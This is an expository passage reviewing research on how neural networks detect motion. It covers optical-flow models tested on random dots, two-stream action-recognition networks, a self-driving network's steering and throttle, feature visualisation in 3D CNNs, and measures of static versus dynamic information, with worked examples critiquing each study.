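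The new network also overestimated the speed of slow movements in these displays and underestimated the speed of fast ones. A similar effect occurs with stripes that repeat every 20 pixels. Reversing their contrast is the same as shifting them by 10 pixels, so if the contrast reverses during a step, 2 pixels to the right looks like 8 to the left, and 8 to the right looks like 2 to the left. The effect is less regular for dots because they contain stripes of many widths. Rideaux and Welchman found the same tendency in a simulation with moving edges and four simple filters. They cite some evidence that people make this error too, but say that this needs a direct test.

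### The same motion without the picture

Random dots are a harder test of whether a network measures motion independently of what is moving. For *Object segmentation from common fate*, Tangemann, Kümmerer and Bethge (2024) made 100 test videos of an object moving in front of a moving background, then replaced the picture with 500 dots that moved in the same way. No single frame shows the object, but people can see it as soon as the dots move.

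The researchers rewrote Simoncelli and Heeger's 1998 motion-energy model, which the pair had fitted to recordings from MT, as a convolutional network with fixed weights and compared it with 40 optical-flow networks. For every model, they trained the same kind of second network, on the ordinary videos only, to mark the moving object from the motion estimates. The score is the overlap (IoU) between the marked area and the object, as in *Network Dissection*.

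| Source of the motion estimates | Ordinary videos | Random dots |
|---|---|---|
| Motion-energy model | 0.759 | 0.600 |
| GMFlow (best flow network on dots) | 0.885 | 0.381 |
| FlowNet2 SD | 0.828 | 0.377 |
| PWC-Net | 0.729 | 0.347 |
| RAFT | 0.886 | 0.132 |
| FlowFormer++ (best on ordinary videos) | 0.908 | 0.092 |

Except for FlowFormer++, each row shows the version of the network that did best on dots. The networks that did best on ordinary videos were among the worst on dots, and their flow maps often showed no sign of the object. In a separate test of identifying shapes, only the motion-energy model matched people.

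Tangemann and colleagues explain that the flow networks compute features for each frame separately and then match them across frames. Features learned from textured objects may not work for dots. The motion-energy model filters pixels directly across frames and usually uses more than two frames, which helps resolve ambiguous matches. The main comparison doesn't show which of these differences matters more. Hand-designed weights are probably not essential, since the 2021 version of MotionNet learned from photographs and could still estimate the direction of moving dots. But it only had to find one overall direction in a small window, which is much easier than outlining an object.

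De Jong and colleagues expected FlowNetS to cope well with unfamiliar images because its units resemble Gabor filters. The dot test doesn't refute this prediction, because the 40 networks include several of FlowNetS's successors but not FlowNetS itself. The test does show that a network can measure flow accurately on ordinary videos without having learned a general method for measuring motion.

De Jong and colleagues also propose replacing the learned units with a fixed bank of Gabor filters, extended to rotation and dilation, and training only the layers that refine the flow. If that worked, it would show that such filters are sufficient, but the retrained layers might use them differently from how FlowNetS uses its own units. A stricter test would leave the later layers unchanged and replace the learned units with the fitted formulas, much as Olah and Cammarata wrote their own curve detectors.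 If the altered network then made the same errors as the original on random dots, which were not used in training or fitting, that would be much better evidence than a resemblance between filters.

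## Motion detectors in networks trained for other tasks

FlowNetS and MotionNet learned to detect motion because they were trained to measure it. A network trained to name the action in a video only has to output the right label, such as "billiards", and a green table in a single frame may be enough for that. Testing whether such a network detects motion requires some care, because many other things in a video change along with motion.

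### A network that receives optical flow

Many networks for action recognition have two streams. One takes an ordinary video frame, and the other takes optical flow, which a separate program computes beforehand. Feichtenhofer, Pinz and colleagues studied such a network in *What have we learned from deep representations for action recognition?* (2018). Its two streams follow the VGG-16 design and join at the last convolutional layer. The network had learned to classify the videos in UCF101, a dataset that covers 101 kinds of action.

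In this network, a unit with a rectifier and a single weight of 1 on the horizontal flow u responds to all rightward motion but no leftward motion. MotionNet had to learn direction selectivity by comparing frames, but this network's input already encodes direction. The study can therefore show what a network does with motion that another program has already measured, but not that learning to recognise actions produces low-level motion detectors.

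A network can find an object's border by comparing the motion of neighbouring regions. If an object moves right at 2 pixels per frame in front of a still background, the values of the horizontal motion u along a row might be 0, 0, 0, 2, 2, 2. The filter [−1, 0, 1] gives 0, 2, 2, 0, which marks the border even if the object and the background have the same colour. In an extended version of the study, published in 2020, the researchers found filters of this general kind in the early layers of the motion stream. One of them responded most strongly to vertical motion in the centre and horizontal motion around it.

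The spatial patterns of such filters may not come from motion. In the 2020 version, the researchers also examined a network whose streams were not connected during training, and found similar patterns in both. They think this is because both streams started from weights trained on ImageNet photographs.

### Steady and changing motion

To see what excites a unit, Feichtenhofer and colleagues applied activation maximisation to both inputs at once, starting from a noise image and a noise sequence of flow maps. They penalised change in space and change in time separately:

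R = Σ (κ(Δₓ² + Δᵧ²) + χΔₜ²)

Δₓ and Δᵧ are the differences between neighbouring values across and down the map, and Δₜ is the difference between one frame and the next at the same pixel. The sum runs over all pixels and frames. Most of the pictures use κ = 1 and a χ of 10, 5, 1 or 0. When χ is 0, the flow can change freely from frame to frame.

They call the results slow and fast, but the penalty doesn't act on speed. If the horizontal flow at a pixel is 5, 5, 5, 5 over four frames, the motion is fast and the penalty for change in time is zero. If the flow is 1, −1, 1, −1, the motion is slow and the penalty is 12χ. What χ separates is steady motion from changing motion. (Another penalty limits large values, and so limits speed itself.)

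One unit in the motion stream preferred upward motion at every setting of χ, with smaller movements when χ was above 0. Feichtenhofer and colleagues conclude that the unit responds to a direction largely regardless of speed, which would help a network recognise running at any pace. The constant direction is good evidence that the unit responds to direction, because neither penalty favours one. The evidence on speed is weaker because the researchers scaled the values in each picture to that picture's own range, which makes speeds hard to compare between pictures. Showing the unit uniform upward flow at many speeds would measure its speed preference directly.

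### A unit that fits billiards

The study's main example is a unit in the layer where the two streams join. Its synthesised image contains blobs of several colours, and its synthesised flow contains circular regions moving in a straight line. With χ at 0, the flow became a burst of motion accelerating in several directions, which the 2018 paper compares to the white ball hitting the others in billiards. According to the 2020 version, no other unit in the layer responded as strongly to the billiards videos in the test set. The unit is not specific to billiards, since it also responded to other ball sports.

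A second unit seems to match videos of people playing the tabla, a pair of drums. With strong penalties on all change, the search produced a skin-coloured blob that moves sideways, perhaps the drummer's head. Without the penalty on change in time, it produced a drum with hands near it and a rapid oscillation where the hands would strike it. Feichtenhofer and colleagues describe this as the emergence of "true spatiotemporal features", meaning that one unit links a particular appearance to a particular motion.

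Such pictures don't show how strong the link is. Suppose coloured blobs add 5 to a unit's sum and moving circles add another 5.

| Input | Activation with a bias of 0 | Activation with a bias of −6 |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured blobs without motion | 5 | 0 |
| Moving circles without blobs | 5 | 0 |
| Both | 10 | 4 |

Synthesis would give the same two pictures for either unit, because both respond most strongly to blobs and circles together. But only the unit with the negative bias needs both in order to respond.

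Feichtenhofer and colleagues also argue that the billiards unit's two inputs, image and flow, interact. When they changed the penalty on the flow, the synthesised image changed too, although the penalty on the image stayed the same. If the unit merely added its inputs, the best image would not depend on the flow, so this is some evidence of interaction. However, the search can also reach a different image because it starts from different noise, so judging this result requires knowing how much the image varies between runs with the same penalties. A more direct test would combine the frames of billiards videos with the flow from other videos.

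The pictures also helped to find shortcuts. The network classified more than 90% of the test videos correctly for both "apply eye make-up" and "apply lipstick", although the two actions look much alike. The flow that most strongly activated the lipstick output contained moving eyes. The researchers suspect that people in this video collection tend to keep their eyes still while someone applies eye make-up but not while someone applies lipstick. If so, the lipstick output responds to eye movement rather than to the motion of applying lipstick.

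### Steering and throttle in a driving network

Yellapragada, Anderson and colleagues (2018), in *Motion Selectivity of Neurons in Self-Driving Networks*, studied a network that predicted a vehicle's future steering and throttle from video alone. Its input was ten frames from a left and a right camera, and it was not trained to compute optical flow.

The researchers first synthesised inputs for an earlier, smaller network. The first-layer patterns looked like motion detectors, but this was hard to quantify, and the pictures for later layers were noisier, so they altered real videos instead. They chose clips in which the driving hardly varied and the network predicted it well, then sped them up by taking frames further apart or slowed them down by computing extra frames in between.

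Faster clips led to sharper steering and more throttle, and slower clips did the opposite, so both outputs could depend on optical flow. Shuffling the frames cancelled the steering predictions, and reversing them turned left into right. Neither change had much effect on the throttle, which still rose with playback speed when the frames were out of order.

The brightness of one pixel illustrates the difference. Suppose a brightness gradient with a slope of 10 per pixel moves right past the pixel at 1 pixel per frame.

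| Version of the clip | Brightness over four frames | Speeds from the flow equation | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90, 80, 70, 60 | 1, 1, 1 | 125 |
| Twice as fast | 90, 70, 50, 30 | 2, 2, 2 | 500 |
| Reversed | 60, 70, 80, 90 | −1, −1, −1 | 125 |
| Shuffled | 70, 90, 60, 80 | −2, 3, −2 | 125 |

The steering predictions followed the same pattern as the speeds, and the throttle predictions followed the same pattern as the variance. Yellapragada and colleagues conclude that the network uses optical flow to steer and sets the throttle according to how much the pixels vary over time.

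An experiment that varied only the playback speed would have suggested, wrongly, that the throttle output detects motion. The error might go unnoticed in ordinary driving, because pixels vary more when the vehicle moves faster. But variance, like motion energy, also rises with contrast, so a network that relies on variance should predict more throttle on a high-contrast road. Changing the contrast of the clips would test this.

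Variance fits, but so does the difference between the brightest and darkest values, which is 30 in both the original and shuffled clips. The total change from frame to frame does not fit, because shuffling raises it from 30 to 70.

For steering, the reversed clips are better evidence than the shuffled ones that the network uses motion. Shuffled driving videos are unlike anything in the training data, and that alone might have made the predictions collapse. Reversed videos were also absent from training, but the predictions changed in the way expected from optical flow. Swapping the two cameras' images, or removing the difference between them, did not much change the effect of playback speed, so that effect does not seem to come from stereo depth.

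Yellapragada and colleagues suggest that the two outputs differ because turning is easier to detect than driving straight ahead for a filter that works the same way everywhere. When a vehicle turns, the whole scene shifts sideways, so one filter can detect the shift at every position. When it drives straight ahead, the scene expands from a point, so the left half moves left and the right half moves right. A network can still learn to detect expansion, since some of FlowNetS's units preferred expanding waves, but the driving network may not have needed such units if variance predicted the throttle well enough.

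### First-layer filters learned from raw video

Researchers can check a network's first layer directly for direction selectivity if its filters span several frames. *Your head is there to move you around* (2021) trained such a network, a three-dimensional ResNet, to predict its own movement through a simulated environment. The network's responses accounted well for recordings from the dorsal visual pathway, which includes the motion area MT, in monkeys and other primates.

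In the same study, the first-layer filters of I3D, a well-known network for action recognition, are selective for orientation but not for direction. The same is true of a network that learned without labels, by predicting how videos of human actions continue. When a network was trained the same way on videos of simulated self-motion, its filters became selective for direction too. Direction selectivity therefore depends on the training videos and doesn't require labels. However, the two sets of videos differ in many ways, and the comparison doesn't establish which difference is responsible.

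### Splitting a preferred clip into texture and motion

Beyond the first layer, one can synthesise the clip that most excites a three-dimensional filter, but such clips are hard to read because texture and motion change together. Li and Li (2025), in *Feature Visualization in 3D Convolutional Neural Networks*, separate the two. They first synthesise a clip of 16 frames. They then look for one still image I and, for each frame t, a displacement map Dₜ that together reproduce the clip:

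Vₜ(p) = I(p + Dₜ(p))

Each pixel p of frame t copies its value from the still image, at the position that the displacement map gives. If I is the row 10, 10, 10, 90, 90, 90 and the displacement is −1 everywhere, each pixel copies its left-hand neighbour. The result is 10, 10, 10, 10, 90, 90, the same edge one pixel further right. (The first pixel has no left-hand neighbour and keeps its value.)

Many other maps would give the same frame. The fourth pixel has to copy a dark pixel, but a displacement of −2 or −3 would also work, and the sixth pixel could stay where it is. Li and Li therefore penalise roughness in the displacement maps. In the example, −1 is the only displacement that works for every pixel, so this penalty selects the right answer. They also penalise roughness in the still image and any difference between it and the first frame. Fitting the still image and the maps together,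 without first synthesising a clip, often failed.

Li and Li applied the method to I3D, C3D, which was trained to classify sports videos, and a network that compresses and rebuilds videos. Many filters responded most strongly to patches of jittering texture, with neighbouring patches moving in different directions. The patterns became more complex in deeper layers. Li and Li judged these results by eye because they had no correct answers to compare them with.

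Some of the jitter may come from the method, because the formula can express change only as displacement. If a grey patch gets brighter and darker without moving, the fit has to copy bright and dark pixels from elsewhere in the still image, and the map shows motion where there is only flicker. The jitter could also be a temporal version of the fine, meaningless patterns that activation maximisation produces in still images. Li and Li shift and rescale the clip slightly at random during the search, but unlike Feichtenhofer and colleagues, they don't penalise change between frames. They could check the method on two handmade filters, one that responds to steady rightward motion and one that responds to flicker, since only the first should produce a displacement map that shows motion.

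### Measuring static and dynamic information

None of these studies shows how much a video network relies on motion overall. Kowal, Siam and colleagues (2022) tried to measure this in *A Deeper Dive Into What Deep Spatiotemporal Networks Encode*. They call information static if a single frame can supply it and dynamic if it requires several frames.

The researchers made two kinds of video pair. The videos in a static pair have the same frames in a different order. Those in a dynamic pair show the same events in two artistic styles, so the colours and textures differ but the movements don't. For each unit, the researchers averaged the activation over each clip and computed the correlation between the two members of a pair across many videos. A unit counts as static if the correlation exceeds 0.5 only for static pairs, dynamic if it does so only for dynamic pairs, and joint if it does so for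 both.

To score a whole layer, they used the formula

share of factor F = exp(S_F) / (exp(S_static) + exp(S_dynamic) + exp(1))

where S is the layer's average correlation for one kind of pair, and exp(1) stands for pairs of identical videos, which have a correlation of 1. (The paper writes S as a sum over the units, but a value of 1 for identical pairs only makes sense for an average.)

Kowal and colleagues describe the result as the percentage of units that encode a factor, which is misleading because a layer with a correlation of 1 for static pairs and 0 for dynamic pairs would still score 16% dynamic and 42% static. A dynamic score of about 20% is therefore not far above the minimum.

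Nearly all the single-stream video networks encoded mostly static information. I3D had about the same share of dynamic information as C2D, whose filters each cover only one frame. This agrees with the lack of direction-selective filters in I3D's first layer.

The main exception was SlowFast, which has two streams but receives no optical flow. Its slow stream takes 8 frames and its fast stream takes 32 from the same stretch of video. The fast stream had many purely dynamic units. When the two streams were trained together, the fast stream passed some dynamic information to the slow one, raising the slow stream's dynamic share by 3.3 percentage points.

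These purely dynamic units are the best evidence here that learning to recognise actions from raw frames can produce sensitivity to motion, because they have to be sensitive to the order of the frames. A unit that detects shapes can also score well on dynamic pairs while using only one frame, since restyling a video leaves the outlines of objects largely intact. The researchers acknowledge this confound in a later version of the study. But such a unit would score well on static pairs too, because shuffling the frames doesn't alter the shapes in them, so it would count as joint rather than purely dynamic.

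This test would miss some responses to motion. Shuffling barely affected the driving network's throttle predictions. A unit that behaved the same way would count as static or joint, even if it responded to how much a pixel varies over time, which no single frame shows.

### Which videos require motion

Kowal and colleagues also compared three sets of training videos. Kinetics-400 has many kinds of human action. Diving48 has 48 kinds of dive, which its designers chose so that still frames would not be enough to identify them. Something-Something-v2 has actions such as moving an object from left to right or from right to left. The table gives the shares for the last layer of SlowFast's two streams, each trained alone. The last two columns give the correlations calculated from these shares with the formula above.

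| Stream and training videos | Dynamic share | Static share | Dynamic correlation | Static correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, Kinetics-400 | 21.4% | 38.4% | 0.37 | 0.95 |
| Slow, Diving48 | 23.1% | 34.0% | 0.38 | 0.77 |
| Slow, Something-Something-v2 | 23.6% | 32.6% | 0.38 | 0.70 |
| Fast, Kinetics-400 | 27.3% | 30.9% | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| Fast, Diving48 | 23.8% | 27.3% | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| Fast, Something-Something-v2 | 28.5% | 23.0% | 0.47 | 0.25 |

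The figures for Something-Something-v2 come from the later version, *Quantifying and Learning Static vs. Dynamic Information in Deep Spatiotemporal Networks*. In the first version, the slow stream's dynamic share on these videos was 28.2%, about 5 points higher than on Diving48. In the later version, the difference is half a point.

The researchers conclude that Diving48 is a poor test of whether a network uses motion and that Something-Something-v2 is a better one. The shares give this only limited support. The slow stream's dynamic correlation is nearly the same on all three datasets, so its dynamic share rises only because its static correlation falls. The researchers also used different videos to make the pairs for each dataset, and a correlation depends on how much those videos differ from one another.

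In their second, more convincing experiment, they trained and tested both streams on shuffled frames and compared the accuracy with normal training. The streams kept much of their accuracy on Kinetics-400 and Diving48 but lost considerably more on Something-Something-v2. A network can therefore classify many of the dives from frames without their original order. It may still need more than one frame, because a shuffled clip contains every pose of the dive.

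### Removing and discouraging static units

In the later version, Kowal and colleagues also set units in the last layer of a trained SlowFast network to zero and tested the network on Something-Something-v2. Zeroing the most dynamic 70% of units reduced accuracy by 5% more than zeroing the most static 70%. The network therefore depends somewhat more on the dynamic units, as one would expect for these videos.

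The same test gave a less intuitive result for MATNet, a network that outlines moving objects using optical flow as well as a video frame. The test videos showed camouflaged animals, which are hard to see unless they move. In one layer, removing the 40% of units that were most static reduced the score to zero. Static units can apparently be essential even when motion reveals the object, although removing so many units from a middle layer may disrupt later layers whatever the units encode. Removing random units for comparison would normally control for this, but the researchers chose them from the units least biased towards the layer's dominant factor, because an unrestricted choice was more likely to include units with a large effect.

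They also changed the training with a method called StaticDropout, which repeatedly switches off some units in the last layer and is more likely to pick those with high static correlations. The table shows the results for a three-dimensional ResNet-50 on Something-Something-v2.

| Training | Accuracy | Dynamic units in the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing switched off | 54.2% | 10.7% |
| Ordinary dropout (units chosen at random) | 54.6% | 18.2% |
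| StaticDropout, 10% of units | 55.2% | 56.9% |
| StaticDropout, 30% of units | 54.6% | 53.6% |
| StaticDropout, 50% of units | 54.0% | 80.0% |

The share of dynamic units rose from about 11% to 80%, while accuracy stayed within 1.2 points. Two networks can therefore classify the same videos about equally well with very different mixtures of static and dynamic units. The difference mattered a little more on another split of the videos, in which the objects shown with an action during testing never appear with that action during training. There, StaticDropout reached 51.2%, compared with 49.8% for ordinary dropout, and it helped most with the rarest actions.
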